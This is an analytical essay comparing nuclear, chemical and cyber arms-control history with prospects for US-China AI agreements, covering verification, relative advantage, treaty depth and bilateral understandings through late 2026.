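The veto probably mattered less than the argument over it suggests. Punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb could have meant war under any voting rules. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, and would not give up the bomb without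 controls it trusted.

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this period for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and concluded that radical schemes to control a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support may be weak and partly cynical. If the United States or China proposed strict international control of AI, it would therefore give better evidence of its willingness to accept such control by also stating what it would give up first.

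### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1963 the United States was still well ahead in nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union had enough to devastate it. The two governments and Britain wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on the inspections they thought they needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven a year, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

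The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963 by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, for example with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. It reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both countries conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

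China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In July 1963 it called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the existing powers' nuclear monopoly, and proposed destroying all nuclear weapons instead. China had not yet tested a bomb, and a first test is easier above ground. Its suspicions had some basis, because President John F. Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether Moscow would help stop China from getting the bomb. China held its first test in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. France, which was also developing its arsenal, refused to sign.

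Jin Liang made a similar argument about AI in a Beijing Daily commentary on the A Coruña summit, writing that early rules favour countries already ahead and that China needs room to catch up. But the A Coruña declaration would not have stopped China from doing anything it was about to do, whereas the 1963 test ban treaty, had China joined, would have prohibited the nuclear test it was preparing.

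The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

China's 1964 nuclear test put it among the countries that could keep their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it denounced the treaty as unfair and stayed out until March 1992. By then it had a working arsenal. France had announced in 1991 that it would join, and China was trying to repair its reputation after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Membership limited China's freedom to export nuclear technology, which it had used to help Pakistan's weapons programme, but did not require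 China to give up any warheads or submit its weapons plants to inspection.

China's change of position suggests that it might accept an AI treaty more readily if it were already among the leaders in AI and the treaty let it stay there. Other countries might then object instead. The nuclear bargain still causes resentment. In May 2026, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

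### How parity, satellites and inspectors made deals possible

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing the number of American and Soviet missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused. It then built missiles quickly, and by about 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. The United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Neither side now had a large overall lead that a freeze would make permanent.

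In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. This looked unequal, and critics in Congress complained, but the agreement did not restrict bombers or warheads, in which the United States led.

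The United States and the Soviet Union could verify their 1972 arms control agreements without inspectors because they had satellites. Each had been photographing the other from space for about a decade. A missile silo takes many months to dig and is hard to hide, so satellites would detect a new one before it was finished. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its missiles.

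But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The negotiators limited missiles, which they could count, and both governments went on adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed. An AI treaty could easily have the same flaw. If it capped the number of data centres because satellites can find them, developers could put more and better chips in each one.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, eliminating ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Many travelled on trucks that could be hidden in a forest or a shed, so satellites alone couldn't verify compliance. Inspectors visited bases to count the missiles, watched their destruction, and stayed outside one missile factory in each country to check what came out.

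The Soviet Union was ahead in these missiles and gave up more than twice as many. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to spend less on arms, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. A country that leads in one type of weapon can therefore accept a larger cut if the deal removes a threat that matters more to it than its lead. Trump's argument against opening up AI "when you're leading" leaves out this possibility, though probably no Chinese AI system currently frightens Washington as much as those missiles frightened Moscow.

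China was not a party to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and built a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2017 the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific estimated that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had joined. The United States withdrew in 2019. Its main stated reason was that Russia was cheating, but American officials also complained about China, whose growing strength had made a two-country limit harder to defend.

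### Why both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to give up little of military value. Modern armies can protect themselves from gas, which is hard to control once released and can blow back on the side using it. Congress had already ordered, in 1985, the destruction of most of the American stockpile. China says it had no stockpile when it joined, though it declared some former production sites.

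China and the United States also each had something to gain from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It requires countries to destroy chemical weapons they abandoned on another country's territory, so Japan had to clear the munitions its army had left in China during the Second World War. American chemical companies wanted ratification because members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Even so, the Senate approved the convention by only 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds majority.

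The inspections went beyond anything Washington would accept for biology four years later, when it rejected the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants, and any member can request a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere. To reduce the risk to secrets, the negotiators included a procedure called managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or put away papers but requires it to try to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. Data centre inspections could use a version of this, although inspectors would need to examine the model, which is also the most sensitive item there.

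The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security. This provision is untested because no member country has ever requested such an inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties in December 2025, and international inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023, according to SIPRI (2026). Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but then violated the convention by using chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards.

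The case gives some hope for binding AI limits, because it involved the United States and China, a large commercial industry and foreign inspectors. But neither country was giving up a weapon it expected to win a war with. A similar AI treaty might ban a use that neither military values, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons by itself.

### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Signed in 2010, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, required data exchanges and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

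In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's growing arsenal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said true arms control was impossible without China (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

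The end of the treaty has also made the arsenals harder to measure. Kristensen and Korda (2026) pointed out in *World nuclear forces* that analysts can no longer use the figures Washington and Moscow declared under it. The SIPRI estimates below are for January 2026.

| Country | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
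| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

The American and Russian figures for deployed warheads are above New START's limit partly because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying only one warhead, which made the limit looser than it looks.

### Why China refuses three-way talks

China says its nuclear arsenal is on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that they must make large cuts first. It refused to join arms control talks when the first Trump administration invited it in 2020, and refused again when New START expired. On 16 October 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, 凤凰网 reported.

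As with compute, the effect of a limit on warheads depends on its type. If the United States, Russia and China all froze their stockpiles, the United States would keep about six warheads for every Chinese one, and halving every stockpile would not change that ratio. A common ceiling of 1,000 warheads would require the United States to give up 2,700 and Russia 3,400, while China could add 380.

Washington also has grounds for its position. SIPRI says China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country, and could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States by about 2030. If Washington and Moscow reduced their arsenals while China kept building, the United States could eventually face two rivals with arsenals as large as its own. Still, even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the current US or Russian stockpile.

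Russia's ambassador in Geneva added another condition, saying Russia would take part only if Britain and France did too, because they are American allies, according to Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026). Britain and France together have 595 warheads, almost as many as China, so if China should be included because of the size of its arsenal, it is hard to explain why they should stay out. Adding countries makes the talks fairer to some participants but also harder to finish.

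On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

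The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This could be an opening, but Mao had restated the refusal only a month earlier, and Xi may simply have been polite because he was hosting the other two presidents. That morning Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. Cutting that many from the American stockpile would leave 1,700, still almost three times as many as China has. If China really made the offer, it objects to the terms of a deal and not to limits themselves.

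Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, observed in the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries had held nuclear discussions with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Direct contacts between Washington and Beijing have been fragile. China did not follow up on nuclear talks held in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the two governments quietly resumed discussions in 2026, partly about American accusations that China had held a secret nuclear test in 2020.

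### Whether treaties change behaviour

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s, some scholars took this as evidence that treaties work without much enforcement, and that most violations come from confusion or lack of capacity, which advice and assistance can fix. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but rejected this conclusion. They argued that governments often choose to write and join treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

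Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually tempts each side more to cheat, so it needs a stronger punishment to deter cheating. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a deep one.

The repeated game described earlier can illustrate this. Suppose racing by both sides is worth 1 to each. A shallow treaty is worth 2 to each side, and cheating on it is worth 2.25 for one round. To keep the treaty, each government needs to put a weight of at least (2.25 − 2)/(2.25 − 1), or 0.2, on the next round. If a deeper treaty is worth 3 and cheating on it is worth 5, the minimum weight is 0.5. If a very deep treaty is worth 4 and cheating on it is worth 9, the minimum rises to 5/8, or 0.625. The same two governments could therefore keep the shallow treaty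 for decades but break the very deep one immediately, even though it is worth the most to both.

Several of the nuclear cases fit the argument that rival powers keep agreements that require little of them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let its main parties continue testing underground, and the 1972 SALT I interim agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union add warheads. China could keep its nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT. The AI texts that both Washington and Beijing have endorsed require even less, so compliance with them is weak evidence that either government would comply with a cap on AI training.

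Some arms control treaties did require large changes. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty, many of them nearly new. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* noted that only North Korea had withdrawn from the NPT in 50 years, and that no country had produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

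But destroying weapons doesn't prove that a treaty caused the destruction. Congress had decided to scrap most American chemical weapons before the convention existed, and Gorbachev wanted to cut Soviet forces anyway. The NPT is especially hard to judge, because countries that never wanted the bomb had the least reason to stay out. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviewed 13 statistical studies with differing results and asked whether statistics could settle the question.

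South Korea and Taiwan are perhaps more informative, because the NPT prohibited something they were pursuing. Both joined the treaty and both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s. They stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, threatened to withdraw its support, though the treaty's inspections and rules helped Washington make its case. This supports Downs and colleagues' view that deep commitments need enforcement. No country has comparable power over the United States or China, so each would have to enforce an AI treaty against the other, mainly by threatening to resume whatever it had stopped.

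### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Case | Who was ahead | What states could verify | What the limit cost | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | United States, by far | Almost everything, on paper | The bomb, or the chance to build one | No one, by design |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States | Tests above ground, from a distance | Little, since underground tests continued | China, France |
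| NPT, 1968 | The five countries with the bomb | Civilian nuclear material | The right to a bomb, for most members | China and France until 1992; India, Israel, Pakistan |
| US-Soviet agreements, 1972 | Roughly equal | Launchers, by satellite | Little, since warheads could increase | China, Britain, France |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Soviet Union, in number | Missiles and factories, by inspection | A whole class of missiles | China |
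| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mattered little | Declared plants and stocks | Weapons of declining value | A few states |
| New START, 2010–2026 | Roughly equal | Deployed weapons, by inspection until 2020 | Moderate cuts | China, Britain, France |
| Three-way nuclear talks (refused by China) | United States and Russia | Not yet discussed | China's build-up | Britain and France, unless Russia gets its way |

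Rival powers could agree to arms control without being roughly equal, but whenever the weaker side had a real choice, it refused limits that would have made a large lead permanent. It usually waited until it had caught up or the rules recognised its position. China is therefore likely to refuse a freeze on AI capabilities for as long as it thinks it is behind, and even more likely to refuse if it thinks it is catching up.

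The comparison between arms control and AI is weaker on cost. Scrapping a missile saves a government the cost of maintaining it, while giving up a large training run costs a company products it could have sold. The Chemical Weapons Convention did regulate private industry, but companies could still make almost everything they were already selling. A cap on frontier training would restrict what the leading AI companies most want to make.

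AI also has far more users than nuclear weapons ever had, and its military and civilian uses are harder to separate. This would be less of a problem for a treaty that restricted only the few developers able to train the largest models, but the number of such developers may grow.

The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, and missile silos were still a meaningful thing to limit when the talks ended. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit on training computation would allow more capable models every year. Negotiators could deal with some of this by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. But they would then have to define the forbidden purpose of an AI model, which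 is harder when its developer may not know everything it can do.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of having enough warheads. For decades China kept only a few hundred, because it thought that the ability to destroy some cities in retaliation would deter an attack, so it could tolerate being far behind in numbers. If Washington or Beijing believes that a modest lead in AI could become decisive, it cannot be sure that any position short of first is safe.

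## What happened to earlier attempts at rules for cyberspace

Cyber diplomacy is probably the closest technological precedent for AI rules, because hacking tools have more in common with AI than missiles do. Hacking tools are software, which anyone can copy in seconds and store on an ordinary computer. A company can test its own defences with the same program a spy uses to break into someone else's network. Criminals and government hackers have both misused Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing product. Private companies also own most of the networks and data centres that governments attack and defend.

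Cyberspace is an imperfect precedent for AI because limits on frontier AI should be easier to check. A small team can write hacking tools on laptops, while developers of frontier AI need thousands of advanced chips.

### The UN talks since 1998

In 1998 Russia proposed the first General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security. It mainly asked governments for their views, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Russia hoped it would lead to a treaty restricting "information weapons", a treaty the United States did not want. From 2005 to 2008 the United States was the only country to vote against the yearly version of the resolution.

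Small groups of government experts did most of the later work. There were six rounds of these groups, starting in 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The first round failed, but in 2013 American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that existing international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace.

In September 2011 China and Russia, joined by Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a code of conduct. Governments that accepted it would promise not to use networks for hostile acts, and to help curb information that incites terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that undermines another country's political and social stability. The sponsors submitted a revised version in January 2015. The code was voluntary, and the UN General Assembly never adopted it.

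The experts had more success in July 2015, when they agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these, states should not damage one another's power grids or other critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to hacking, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. States should also protect their own infrastructure, help countries under attack, report software flaws, secure supply chains and respect human rights online.

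The norm on critical infrastructure covers only activity that already violates a state's obligations under international law, so it adds little where governments disagree about the law. It also covers damage but not preparation for it. In 2024 the United States and several allies said Chinese government hackers had broken into American energy, water and transport systems to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, Beijing could argue that it has kept to the norm.

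The next expert group broke down in June 2017. The United States wanted the group's report to confirm how the right of self-defence, the law of war and the rules on countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. In 2018 the Assembly set up two rival bodies, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021.

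In July 2025 UN members agreed by consensus to replace these temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. It discusses threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for poorer countries, and will be reviewed every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. It also works by consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that progress could stall if members take this to require unanimity.

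The Trump administration could have blocked the Global Mechanism on cybersecurity but didn't. Seven months later, it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. One plausible reason is that the Global Mechanism can't agree on anything without American consent, while the AI panel's 40 experts can publish whatever they agree on.

### What each government meant by security

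American officials used "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from intruders. China and Russia preferred "information security", which also includes guarding against content that a government considers dangerous.

In October 2012, for example, *The New York Times* reported on the wealth of the Chinese premier's family. China blocked the newspaper's website, and hackers whom the paper linked to the Chinese military broke into its network. The US government saw the break-in as the security problem, but under the Chinese and Russian code, China could have called the article itself a threat to political stability and asked other governments to help suppress it.

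This was one of Washington's main reasons for resisting a new agreement. The United States also argued that existing law was enough, as it now does for autonomous weapons, and that nobody could verify a ban on tools so easy to hide.

American officials were less open about another likely reason, that the United States had the most to lose. Xi called it "the strongest country in terms of cyberstrength" at a 2015 news conference with Barack Obama (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, Public Papers of the Presidents). After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance and hacking in 2013, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times said that American cyber attacks were probably a "much sharper weapon" than the country's conventional forces.

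That gave Beijing a good reason to want new rules. An agreement could restrain a stronger rival, support China's control of its own internet, and come from the UN, where China has many friends. It might not have restrained China much, because the 2011 code contained no inspections or penalties and did not specifically address the theft of trade secrets, Washington's main complaint.

Russia's position suggests that governments' support for binding rules depends heavily on the subject. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAMIB, reports that Russia's delegation again stressed the need for legally binding agreements on information security in July 2026. Four months later, Russia blocked treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

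### The Obama-Xi understanding of 2015

The United States got a narrower promise from China by negotiating directly and threatening sanctions. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first such case against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese targets. On 16 September, nine days before he and Xi announced the understanding, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

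In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual ...", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). They also agreed to answer requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year.

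Nearly every part of that sentence limits the promise. It covers theft but not sabotage. The word "knowingly" excuses a government that is unaware of hackers on its territory, and Xi told Obama he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. The promise also covers only theft for commercial advantage, which leaves out ordinary spying. Earlier in 2015 the United States had discovered the theft of government personnel records covering about 22 million people, which American officials blamed on China. The understanding would have allowed that theft and similar American operations against China.

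The United States therefore gave up very little. Obama said at the news conference that it did not spy for commercial gain anyway. China promised to give up more, and avoided sanctions during an important state visit. The understanding was only a political commitment. Obama said the question was whether actions would follow words, and he kept the sanctions available in case China broke it.

The United States and China first agreed between themselves on the wording of the promise about commercial theft. The promise became multilateral in November 2015, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed almost the same wording.

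### What FireEye measured

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, a study of whether Chinese hacking had fallen. FireEye had tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, using evidence from investigating break-ins and monitoring customers' networks. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 "compromises", cases in which hackers entered a network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

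FireEye found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that intrusions fell about 90% over two years and that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

The timing is awkward for anyone who wants to credit the understanding. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. FireEye offered several explanations for the longer decline:

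- Xi was centralising the armed forces' cyber units.
- His anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state resources for their own ends.
- Security companies and newspapers had exposed many Chinese operations.
- The United States had brought criminal charges and threatened sanctions.

The charges against the five officers fit the timing best because they came right before the decline began, though several of the other changes were happening too. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, gave some of the credit to the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. If he was right, the American pressure that produced the understanding may have mattered more than the understanding itself.

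The size of the fall is also uncertain. FireEye could see only its own customers and cases, and it could have mistaken stealthier hacking for a decline. Its monthly chart counts "active" compromises, so a year-long intrusion would presumably appear in 12 monthly totals. The chart could therefore fall because victims were removing hackers sooner, even if new break-ins were just as common. Mandiant, FireEye's investigations arm, found that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 205 days in 2014 and 146 days in 2015. That 29% drop is too small to explain most of a 90% fall, but such long delays in detection mean that FireEye had probably not yet found some of the intrusions from early 2016.

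Hacking of companies had not stopped either. Thirteen of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see them steal data. Other hackers collected files on navigation software, which could help an army or a company. An investigator could not show that such a theft broke the promise without knowing who used the data afterwards. A senior American official said in June 2016 that the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

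By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violations. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the two countries had agreed. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and other targets in a campaign from 2006 to 2018. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The American and British governments said the campaign broke China's promises, and China denied the accusations. No court has tested the charges, because the men are not in American custody.

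By then the Trump administration had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly in response to technology theft. China had less to gain from restraint because it was already being punished. That may have weakened the understanding, but it can't have caused the first violations if the dates in the charges are right.

### Two cybercrime treaties

States have accepted binding rules on cybercrime, mostly for catching private criminals. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires countries to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. The United States helped draft it, signed it on the first day, and ratified it in 2006 with the Senate's consent and without having to pass new laws.

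China never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, also stayed out because it considered the duties to cooperate on cross-border investigations a violation of its sovereignty, according to The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test*. Russia wanted a UN treaty instead. The United States opposed Russia's 2019 resolution to start negotiations but joined the talks after losing the vote, according to EU Cyber Direct.

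Joining the talks seems to have helped narrow the treaty. Russia had wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text mostly covers crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia, which proposed the treaty, now plans to ratify it with reservations.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
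|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | October 2025 |
| Who can join | Council of Europe members, and others by invitation | Any country |
| Parties | 80 in 2025 | 3 ratifications of the 40 needed |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China | Not a party | Signed, has not ratified |

The Biden administration joined the consensus on the UN cybercrime convention in November 2024 but still called the Budapest Convention the "gold standard". It said the United States might not ratify the UN convention until other countries put human rights protections in place, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The U.S. and UN Cybercrime Convention*. Under Trump, American diplomats attended the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025 but did not sign. The State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty", according to The Record's *US declines to join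 more than 70 countries*.

China signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The United States had not signed by 4 December 2026, although 96 countries had, including Britain, Canada and Australia, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The three countries that have ratified it are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* (Verdragenbank).

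Critics fear that authoritarian governments will use the UN convention to get evidence against dissidents abroad. It covers electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and a government can set that penalty for criticism of itself. But it also lets countries refuse requests that aim to punish someone for their political opinions. The Budapest Convention's rules on sharing evidence are broader in one respect, since they apply to any criminal offence. The two treaties differ largely in who can use these rules, because Budapest's members decide which other countries to invite.

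Countries can also ratify a treaty without accepting all of it. All three countries that have ratified the UN convention opted out of its rules for settling disputes. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, which were among the parts the United States had praised most.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The United States and China have each been willing to accept a binding cybercrime treaty when they liked both its content and the forum. The evidence is stronger for the United States, which is legally bound by the Budapest Convention, than for China, which has so far only signed the UN convention. China's legislature has had more than a year to approve it, far longer than it took to approve the agreement on China's new AI organisation. However, 92 other signatories haven't ratified the convention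 either, so the delay may be ordinary.

Forums for AI are dividing in a similar way, between the Council of Europe's AI convention and China's own organisation. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, so its delay in ratifying the AI convention does not necessarily mean it will refuse. The current administration's hostility to global AI governance is a better reason to expect a refusal.

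Neither cybercrime treaty limits what governments' own hackers may do. After 28 years of talks, the only global rules written specifically for state cyber operations are voluntary. This record gives some hope for a treaty requiring countries to outlaw particular private uses of AI, such as fraud or help with making a biological weapon, because both governments want to stop those crimes and could sign one without restricting their armed forces. It is discouraging for limits on military AI or frontier training, where each government would be giving up something it wants for itself.

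The 2015 Obama-Xi understanding is the nearest thing to an exception, because it covered the two governments' own conduct. It named a specific act, and the United States had a penalty ready, but Washington publicly accused China of breaking it little more than three years later. A promise to use AI "responsibly" names no specific act and has no penalty behind it.

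## Why Washington and Beijing prefer direct talks to treaties

In 2015, the United States and China agreed on a promise about commercial hacking in a few weeks. By then, UN members had been discussing cybersecurity for 17 years. Since 2024, the two governments have handled AI in much the same way, through short bilateral understandings. They can reach these quickly, but none limits what either country may build, and it is often hard to find out what the leaders agreed to.

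### What two governments can do more easily than 128

Each country that joins the talks makes a treaty that needs consensus harder to conclude. Suppose each of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is 99% likely to accept a text, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Two governments that are each only 70% likely to accept have a 49% chance of a deal. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments watch one another before deciding, but two fairly reluctant governments can be more likely to reach a deal than a large group of willing ones.

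Two governments can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Suppose an AI understanding is worth −1 to Washington and 2 to Beijing, while a tariff deal is worth 3 to Washington and −1 to Beijing. Each side would refuse one of the deals if it were offered alone, but both gain if the deals are combined. Arms control delegates in Geneva can't easily make such a trade because they have no authority over tariffs.

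In 2026 AI has been part of a wider bargain of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is closely involved in trade policy towards China, also announced AI agreements in May and November. But an AI understanding may then fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months at their September summit, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

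An understanding between leaders needs no vote in the Senate or in China's legislature, and it need not include inspections or involve an international agency. It is also easy to abandon. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended several military channels with the United States without having to give notice or break a treaty. It resumed military contacts only after a summit in November 2023.

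Trump openly dislikes international institutions. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he spoke of protecting national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations" and gave the International Criminal Court as an example, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China's preference for direct talks is less obvious, because it calls the UN the proper place for AI governance. But talks with Washington give Beijing recognition as an equal and a chance to complain about chip export controls to the government that imposes them.

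### The talks under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel for global governance. Washington had already said it would not negotiate over those restrictions, which were probably the subject Beijing cared about most. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

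On 16 November 2024 the two presidents met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it the clearest AI understanding the two countries have reached.

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. Suppose an AI system misreads radar data and falsely warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president still decides whether to fire back, so both countries have kept their promise, even though the false warning could lead to a nuclear launch.

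### Starting again in Beijing

Trump's trip to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open a direct dialogue on AI safety, but he gave few details, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026).

China's Fudan University credited the meeting with putting AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the governments. But the specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

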